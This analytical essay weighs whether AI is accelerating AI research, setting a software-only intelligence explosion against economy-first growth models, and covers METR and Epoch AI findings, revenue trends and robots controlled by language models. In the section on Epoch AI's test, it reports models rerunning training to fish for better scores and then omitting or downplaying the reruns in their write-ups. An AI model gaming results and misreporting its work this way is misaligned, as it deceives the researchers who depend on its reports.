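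METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

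METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

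This is the best evidence so far that better AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement). That analysis would have been especially useful for judging the compute objection.

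The finding surprised some specialists. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt had written that AI was very unlikely to be making all of the staff's work four times faster, and that believing it was would radically shorten Greenblatt's timelines. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

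Mowshowitz also calculates that progress is several months ahead of AI 2027, even though its authors pushed their dates back in 2025. This is roughly consistent with the story's own numbers. If algorithms account for half of AI progress and compute grows at its usual rate, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the overall pace. In the story, OpenBrain reaches that point in January 2027.

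### How much faster the researchers are working

If overall progress has doubled, the researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the size of the effect in three steps:

1. Software is only one source of progress, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Research labor is only one input to software progress, because experiments need compute. If the two inputs matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labor has to increase by the square of the software speedup, which gives a factor of four to nine.
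3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, the required factor is about ten.

A factor of ten is like everyone at the company having ten working days for each day that passes outside, which is different from giving each researcher nine assistants. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, close to Cotra's figure, though people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

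Cotra's second step assumes a higher elasticity than Erdil and Barnett use. With their elasticity of 0.7, making software progress 2.5 times faster would take about 11 times the labor, and tripling its speed would take about 26 times. Labor increases of either size are possible, so METR's finding is compatible with the compute objection. Future progress could help distinguish the two views. Under Erdil and Barnett's fivefold ceiling on software progress, overall progress can't exceed about three times its old pace without extra compute for experiments. If Anthropic went well past that pace while its compute grew at the usual rate, that would be strong evidence against the objection.

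Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, gives superintelligence within a year. METR's main figure can't show whether the acceleration will keep compounding, because it only compares average progress in one period with average progress in another. It shows that the pace has increased, but not that it is still increasing. A company that doubled its speed once and stayed there would produce much the same result.

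Compute may also explain more of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, tripling software progress takes more than seven times the labor if compute for experiments stays the same, but only three times the labor if that compute also triples. When Tadepalli accounts for an increase in compute for experiments, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

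Tadepalli is talking about the chips that researchers use to test ideas, so METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this. But the argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do, so its strength depends on how much the company actually increased its compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a growing stock of chips explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, and a software-only explosion would have to happen without that growth.

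Anthropic has also been cautious about the observed speedup. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI making progress dramatically faster, which Cotra describes as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks METR's report shows the company has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

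### Can AI invent a training method by itself?

METR studied people working with AI. Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a research project alone, which is more relevant to the claim that companies will soon automate AI research. The results appeared in October 2026.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on an AI chip and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch AI then compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

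GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains made outside the task's rules. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their working notes show that they recognized the problem, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. A company relying on such research would need people to check every result, and their time would become another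 bottleneck.

Knowing the human method helped the models less than one might expect, because they had trouble carrying out a research idea as well as thinking of one. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the method in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the original paper.

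The test covers only one invention, and a human team given the same task and 3,000 hours of chip time might also have failed to match a method good enough to publish. Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast and the models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that AI could already run the loop by itself in 2026.

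It is also consistent with METR's finding. AI can make researchers much faster by doing the coding and routine experiments while people still choose the projects and catch the mistakes. OpenAI's figures show a similar division of work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization log 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labor, but in June 2026 they still did less than the people. Tasks that are hard to automate could still slow progress as they take up more of the researchers' time.

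The weak-links problem also applies inside a single company. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's internal figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work AI already does. Epoch AI's test suggests that some of it, such as judging whether a result is real, may be considerably harder.

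## The economy-first route

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to change many industries before it transforms science. A researcher has to run projects that last for months, coordinate with colleagues, handle equipment and judge whether a surprising result is real. Erdil and Barnett think an AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, and most of the money is in those.

### How much growth comes from research

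In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett begin their argument with US figures for 1988 to 2022, when output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more or better equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth left over after accounting for equipment and labor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits private companies' research with only about 0.2 points, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about the same, for a total of 0.4 points, or about 20% of the growth in labor productivity. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing know-how explain much of the rest.

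US companies and investors put about $5 trillion a year into buildings and equipment and about $1 trillion into private research. This five-to-one ratio matches the estimated contributions to growth, about half from capital and a tenth from private research.

By Erdil and Barnett's figures, 10% more labor would raise US output by about 6%, roughly five times the effect of 10% more research. The economy also spends about 20 times more on all labor than on research labor, so a company selling AI workers would find most of its customers outside research. Businesses also have less reason to pay for research because they lose much of the benefit to competitors who copy the results.

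These figures show the total value of automating each kind of work, but a limited supply of AI workers might still go to research first. If research has a fifth of the effect with a twentieth of the labor, each extra researcher adds about four times as much output as an extra worker elsewhere. This somewhat overstates the researchers' contribution, because research budgets also pay for equipment. Most companies couldn't capture that gain, but AI companies can when the research is about AI, because they sell the improved models.

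### What researchers do all day

To see how much of research is pure thinking, Erdil and Barnett took a standard list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, including writing articles and grant applications. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. They also had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations, and again found that much of the work required physical presence or long, complicated projects on a computer.

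Some of the eight tasks they ruled out, such as preparing tissue samples, require manual work, but planning a study of a disease doesn't. They ruled out planning because it takes more than reasoning, and AI agents have become much better at long projects since the essay came out in 2025. AI research experiments also run on chips, so they don't require lab work like preparing tissue samples. The list is therefore good evidence that AI won't soon take over medicine without robots or human assistants, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI company could automate its own research.

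If Erdil and Barnett are right about the order, the changes won't take people by surprise. They expect AI's effects to be "diffuse", reaching a large share of the economy, and "salient", meaning that most people will notice them. In their view, large-scale job losses would change public opinion before AI brought explosive growth or much longer lives. They advise people to plan for AI taking over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades.

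### A loop that runs through factories

Erdil and Barnett still expect growth to accelerate, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. AI takes over some tasks, which raises output. Companies and investors spend part of the extra output on chips, power stations and data. They can then train better AI and run more copies of it, so AI takes over more tasks.

AI companies already run a small version of this loop. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The quarter's spending equaled more than half of its revenue, which was about $17 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

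People still do nearly all the physical work in this loop. That is manageable while AI is a small industry. But *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025) has AI work overtaking human work when the world spends about $10 trillion a year on computing for data centers. In 2024 it spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips. Construction and manufacturing on that scale would need far more workers than these industries have now. Office workers displaced by AI could fill some of the jobs, and robots would have to do much of the rest.

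Robots also determine how far automation can spread. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, according to the estimate Erdil uses. Once AI has taken over that work, it can automate the rest of the economy only with machines that move and lift things.

On the economy-first route, AI can't improve much without new chip plants and power stations, so a shortage of robots would slow AI progress itself. On the superintelligence-first route, the shortage begins to matter after the software loop has ended, when a superintelligence is available to solve it. The AI working on better robots on the economy-first route would be much weaker, perhaps no better than a good human engineer, so a shortage that a superintelligence could end in two years might last for 20.

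### The GATE model

Erdil and Barnett helped turn this loop into a mathematical model, *GATE*, which Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues published in March 2025. *GATE* divides the economy into tasks that differ in how much compute it takes to automate them. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute lets AI do a fixed additional share of all tasks. The remaining compute runs AI workers on those tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. A single planner decides how much the world invests, based on what is best for the average household over its lifetime.

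The model allows for weak links. Its elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do hold back total output. Even so, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) finds that growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth, namely that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers can never change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century.

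With the model's standard settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The model's planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and far more than real investors spend. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for this gap, including fear of future regulation and uncertainty about the cost of automating physical tasks, but can't say which matters most.

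GATE's main problem for the question of robots is what it leaves out. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduces the model to a general audience, acknowledges that the model treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for people in every task, although AI would probably need robots for many of them. The model also omits progress in fields other than AI and the time companies take to adopt new technology. It can't represent a software-only intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, because software in the model can't improve that fast unless the whole economy grows absurdly fast.

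GATE's early growth might happen without robots, but it couldn't last. If AI did 30% of tasks with unlimited labor, and everyone it replaced moved to the other 70%, the effect at GATE's elasticity would be like having about 2.5 times as many workers. (If nobody could change jobs, the figure would be 1.7.) An economy growing at 20% a year would use up a 2.5-fold gain in about five years. To keep growing at that rate, it would have to automate more tasks, and by Barnett's count about two thirds of tasks can't be done remotely.

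### What critics say about research and speed

Critics of the 20% estimate argue that it understates the contribution of research. When a company replaces its typewriters with computers, for example, economists record the change as capital deepening, even though the computers wouldn't exist without research. Many of the benefits also go to businesses that never paid for the research.

Erdil and Barnett accept that the data may undercount research. But productivity differs between countries and decades for many other reasons, so they doubt that research explains even most of the growth in total factor productivity. If they assume that research explains all of it, 10% more research spending has half the effect of 10% more labor on the estimates they cite, instead of a fifth. This supports their claim that automating labor in general is worth more in total. But research has this effect with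 only a twentieth of the labor, so its output per worker is about ten times as high, which makes the case for using scarce AI workers in research much stronger.

AI companies have other reasons to automate their own research early. They pay their researchers so much that even an expensive AI system could be cheaper. Few regulations restrict this work, and the companies can train AI on years of their own code and experiments. Mistakes are also less serious in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many failed ones.

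A deeper disagreement is about AI that is much faster and smarter than people. Erdil expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to think at roughly human speed and to use at least as much computing power as the brains they replace. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks like researching a question online. As AI takes on work that human brains do well, its advantage in speed and cost shrinks.

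Critics answer that if everyone's brain ran 50 times slower and nobody was cleverer than today's median person, technology would surely advance much more slowly. They conclude that AI 50 times faster than people and cleverer than any of them should speed it up. This doesn't quite follow, because having too few workers can cripple a project even when adding people to a full team would barely help. But it would be a strange coincidence if the world already had almost exactly as much thinking as its laboratories and factories could use.

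Companies can also pay extra, even now, to run a model more than ten times faster, and would presumably do so in the few fields where speed is worth most. Erdil's comparison of speeds describes AI when it first manages a task, so it is little help in predicting how good AI will be a few years later. GATE has the same limitation, because its AI workers never do anything that people can't. More compute gives the economy more of these workers and lets them do more human tasks.

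### Revenue since Erdil's forecast

Erdil's timeline depends on how fast AI earns money, so it is possible to check it. In April 2025 Erdil estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people could do remotely, and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, so its sales are a rough measure of how much companies think AI is worth. Three ways of extending the trend gave very different answers:

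- If revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, in 2032 or 2033.
- If annualized revenue kept rising by $20 billion each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries.
- If the growth rate fell by about 30% with each doubling, as Erdil thought most plausible, it would take decades.

Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with roughly a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. The main precedent was the dot-com boom. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

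Nvidia's revenue has grown nearly three times as fast as in Erdil's linear trend. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier, so its annualized revenue rose by an average of about $59 billion each quarter. Annualized revenue is now about $463 billion. If it kept doubling every year, it would pass $20 trillion in early 2032, slightly ahead of Erdil's fastest path.

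The slowdown may have come later than Erdil expected. Nvidia forecasts growth of about 75% in its next fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). A fall from 103% to 75% is close to the 30% drop per doubling in Erdil's preferred forecast. If the next doubling took one year and each later one took about 1.4 times as long as the one before, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion around 2040. This suggests a date a few years earlier than Erdil's median, but it still fits a slow transition.

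AI companies' revenue has grown even faster than Nvidia's. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The two companies had tripled their revenue in 2024 and more than quadrupled it in 2025, so growth was speeding up. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the whole world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't think that is a reasonable forecast, but it means growth must soon slow unless AI transforms the economy.

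Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, but the company calculates this largely by multiplying 28 days of usage fees by 13, so one strong month raises it a lot. Its actual revenue for the September quarter was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in October. According to Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, it would be about $70 billion under Anthropic's accounting method, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Anthropic has also warned investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

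Investors will keep paying for the loop only if they expect a return. Bernstein and Cummings (2026) argue in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that AI is a bubble. They cite several estimates that companies need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion in yearly AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending, about five or six times what they earn now. Revenue would have to grow roughly 50% a year for four years, which is well below the recent pace but extraordinary for an industry of that size.

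### The order of events so far

By late 2026 AI had advanced furthest in code and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI often completes very large software projects if the results are easy to verify. Largely because of this progress, its author's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to a little under 30%.

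The success of coding agents fits both routes. You and Bye suggest that these agents caused the jump in revenue after they became good enough for serious work in late 2025. This fits Erdil and Barnett's prediction that AI companies would earn more from ordinary office work than from scientific genius. But coding is also a large part of AI research, so the most profitable product also helps AI companies improve their own models.

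Erdil's one prediction that separates the routes was that algorithmic progress wouldn't accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This counts against the prediction, because AI had automated only a small part of the economy by then. But a doubling is far short of an explosion, and Anthropic's growing stock of chips may explain some of the speedup.

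Evidence from the labor market is mixed. US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade, according to an analysis by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson reported in Fortune (2026). He thinks businesses are starting to benefit from their earlier investments in AI, but says several more periods of strong growth are needed to confirm a trend. An earlier study of his found that AI was hurting workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations more than others.

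None of this amounts to the waves of mass displacement that Erdil and Barnett expect. Their prediction could still prove correct, because they expect those waves before AI transforms the world, which it hasn't yet done. A better test will be whether AI research continues to accelerate while most office workers keep their jobs.

### Organizations that change slowly

Both routes assume that companies will use AI soon after it becomes good enough. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology and so set the pace of its effects. Kapoor and Narayanan developed this idea earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.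 A Carnegie Endowment map of the debate about AI and jobs puts both of them among "the patient", along with the economist Daron Acemoglu.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and the risk to patients. They want researchers to ask how institutions could make the trials faster, for example by testing some drugs in computer simulations. They also point to self-driving cars, which meet resistance even though they are safer than human drivers.

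They are also cautious about AI research, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This agrees with Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a training method, and suggests that benchmark scores overstate how close AI is to running research by itself.

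The revenue figures show that some organizations can change quickly. Anthropic's annual revenue rate more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. But programmers can often start using a coding agent without waiting for anyone else, and can see immediately whether the code runs. A hospital or a building site has to change many people's work at once, and mistakes there can kill someone.

Robots would face these obstacles more often than software, because they share rooms and roads with people. An employer might have to rearrange a building, satisfy an insurer and win over the staff before a capable robot could start work. If customers adopted robots slowly, there would also be less money for building robot factories. New companies designed around AI could avoid some of the delay because they would have no old habits to change. The special economic zones in AI 2027 are an extreme version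 of this idea. New companies would still need land, electricity and permission to build.

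## What limits robots: control, hardware or training data

The economy-first route needs capable robots early, and a superintelligence would want them as soon as it ran short of people to do physical work. But in August 2026, general-purpose robots still struggled to untangle cables and chop vegetables, according to The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era*.

People who study robots disagree about what limits them. Some blame control: they think the machines are good enough but the software that moves them isn't. If they are right, a much smarter AI could put existing machines to work almost at once. Others blame the hardware, particularly hands that are weak, fragile and have little sense of touch. In that case somebody has to invent and test better parts, which takes time however clever the inventor is. Another possible limit is a shortage of training data, which a smarter AI might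 get around by learning from fewer examples.

### How robots learn

For decades, programmers wrote out every movement of a factory robot in advance. Most developers now train a model instead. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces this approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a language model that could interpret images and trained it to control a robot arm. The model received an instruction and a picture from the robot's camera, and produced numbers for the gripper's next position, its angle and how far to open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture, and the cycle repeated.

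Developers call this a vision-language-action model. It retains much of the language model's knowledge. For example, RT-2 could carry a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although the robot's own training data did not include her.

Text and pictures from the internet don't show how a robot's joints should move, so people have to record those movements separately. Usually a person operates the robot by remote control while a computer stores the camera images and joint positions. The model then learns to predict the operator's next movement. For RT-2, workers recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months, or about 20 a day for each robot. The work can be very dull. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes how an operator can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

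*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that this method is hard to scale up because each recording takes a robot and a person, and only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they are poor teachers of delicate work. Language models could be trained on existing text, but robots have no comparable public stock of data. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and Epoch AI estimates that about 1,000 times as much good text exists.

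In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task itself and training makes whatever worked more likely next time, so it doesn't need a human example for every movement. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has used this method to improve its models' speed and success rate on real tasks. Language models learn mathematics this way by making huge numbers of attempts on a computer, but a robot has to make each attempt in real time and can break something when it fails. Google built an "arm farm" where robots practiced around the clock, but later closed it, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*.

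In a simulation, a robot can fail a million times without breaking anything, but the practice helps only if simulated objects behave like real ones. A rigid box is fairly easy to simulate, but cloth, liquids and the grip of a fingertip on a wet plate are much harder. Inference Magazine expects simulated worlds to help more with planning and coarse movement than with fine motor control.

The gains from simulation can also be narrow. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tested a language model on RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. Training in simulation raised the model's successes from one to 21 out of 540 attempts, and 15 of those were on the two tasks it had practiced. But more than two thirds of the attempts failed because the model ran out of room for its record of the task, so a model with a longer memory might have applied its skills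 more widely.

Video of people using their hands is a much larger source. According to Dohler's *DreamDojo World Model Trains Robots from 44,000 Hours of Human Video*, Nvidia's DreamDojo model learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video. That is about as many hours as an adult is awake in seven and a half years. CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes a system that turns such videos into movements for a robot hand, then creates variations of each movement in simulation.

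Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has the clearest evidence that data on human behavior help. Its Helix 2.5 model tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never seen. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the model completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behavior. These are Figure's own results, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain if the robot's body was the main limit.

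Coefficient Giving cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest robot models for handling objects are trained with only about 1% of the compute used for the leading AI models in other fields. Developers therefore have the compute to train much larger robot models as soon as they have enough data to make it worthwhile.

Robots would also need less data if they could combine skills. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports "the first signs" of this in a model that folded laundry with a robot that had never been recorded folding laundry. If skills carried over freely between robots, 100 tasks and 50 kinds of robot would require at best 150 sets of recordings instead of 5,000. The model is small, with four billion parameters for language and 860 million for movement, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

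π0.7 sometimes failed at tasks the robot was physically able to do. In an early test with an air fryer, it succeeded only 5% of the time. The researchers then spent about half an hour improving their instructions, and its success rate rose to 95%, BusinessGhana reports.

### Could AI operate the machines we already have?

Binder denies that hardware is the bottleneck. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think. Machines have long done skilled work under human control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some of those jobs already require real-time control and a good understanding of how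 objects move.

A commenter under the Inference Magazine article goes further, arguing that a superintelligence wouldn't have to spend years developing special software for robots because it could pilot them itself. People learn to operate an unfamiliar machine by remote control in hours, and the commenter argues that if AI can't do substantially better, there has been no intelligence explosion. The commenter also remembers a video, probably at least ten years old, of a remotely operated robot folding sheets and clearing a table in a messy house.

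Plenty of people around the world would gladly operate a robot over the internet for a dollar or two an hour. If robots lacked only competent control, hotels and warehouses in rich countries should already be full of machines run by operators in poorer ones, but they aren't. Binder answers that remote control has been worth paying for only where a person couldn't be present, such as deep under water.

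Low wages for remote operators might not be enough if the robots work slowly. As a rough example, suppose a robot costs $30,000 and lasts 5,000 hours, which comes to $6 an hour, and its operator earns $1 an hour. If they take three hours to do what a worker on site does in one, the job costs $21, of which $18 pays for the robot. At the on-site worker's speed, it would cost $7.

So the counterexample suggests that people operate these robots slowly or badly, but it doesn't show why. The controls may be clumsy, in which case an AI connected directly to the motors could do much better. Or the robots' hands may be too crude for anyone, including an AI, to use well. Manufacturers also had little reason to develop better machines for a market that hardly existed.

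In one experiment, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded T-shirts with an industrial arm for which it had no folding data. It did about as well as people with hundreds of hours of experience in remote operation, according to ForkLog. TokenFeed reports that π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time and that the people were also new to that arm. If these reports are right, skilled operators failed about one time in five at a task a teenager can do by hand. They would have improved with practice, but part of the difficulty probably lay in the machine and its controls.

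### Language models at the controls

AI came closer to being a general pilot for robots in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra is a general-purpose language model, yet it could specify exactly where a gripper should go. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and that after five attempts it had produced a remarkably good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

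More careful tests followed. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that XDOF, a robotics company, had language models operate a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. RoboDojo compares language models with specialized robot models, and a full run covers 50 layouts of each task, or 2,100 attempts, according to *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026). The specialized model in the last row of the table led RoboDojo's main simulation ranking at the start of December, 环球网 reports in *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

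| Test | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| XDOF, real two-armed robot | GPT-6 Astra (September) | 19.6% |
| XDOF, real two-armed robot | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 41.2% |
| Artificial Analysis, simulated humanoid | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% |
| Artificial Analysis, simulated humanoid | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43% |
| Artificial Analysis, simulated humanoid | GPT-6.2 Sol | 41% |
| RoboDojo, simulation | WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview (specialized) | 36% |

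XDOF's result strongly supports Binder. In two months, a better model more than doubled the success rate on the same set of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, both firsts for an AI on this test. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt 143 times.

The models do well when a small error doesn't matter or the object stays where it is, but badly with things that slip, bend or have to fit exactly. In the simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score for playing a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts by all the models together, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that with a real arm, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

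Speed is a separate problem. Astra stops for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. When someone had it directly control a walking four-legged robot, which takes 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds. Engineers can work around this by having a large model plan while a small, fast one on the robot handles the movements, or by having the large model write a program that then runs without it. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), the second method cut the time spent neither moving nor observing by 32% to 45%, depending on the model.

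Using language models to control robots is also expensive. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a test by Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a task that involved selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but each attempt cost about $5. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) covers much harder tasks from RoboDojo's tests on real robots. The best language model completes about one in ten of these, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees.

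Most of that pays for failed attempts. Even a model that never failed would cost about $12 per attempt, and each attempt takes about three minutes. A person on $30 an hour earns $1.50 in that time. For such jobs, AI has to become much cheaper as well as more reliable.

Playground rates models by their odds of outscoring an older robot model. The best model's odds doubled about every five months for two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September. If the faster pace held for another year, the best model would finish nine in ten of those hard tasks, compared with about a quarter at the slower pace. The faster trend is a poor basis for a forecast a year ahead, because it covers less than three months and most of the rise comes from two models released eight days apart.

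General ability doesn't fully explain these gains. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, coding scores rose a lot but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. OpenAI's robot rating rose by 317 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though its coding scores improved less. Playground believes leading companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots. If that is right, AI that gets better at mathematics and programming won't automatically become good at piloting robots, at least at present levels of ability, and companies will still need some physical data.

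Real workplaces are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, a test that opened to the public on November 28, has ten scenes from actual jobs, such as making coffee and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical handling, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

### Hands, touch and wear

Even an excellent pilot is limited by the robot's hands. The average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. According to Inference Magazine, NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry nine kilograms and the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which its maker calls the most advanced of its kind, only four. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one hand from the Chinese robot maker Unitree has 94 sensors. Inference Magazine concludes that perfect software would let current robots do some valuable work but nowhere near everything people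 do.

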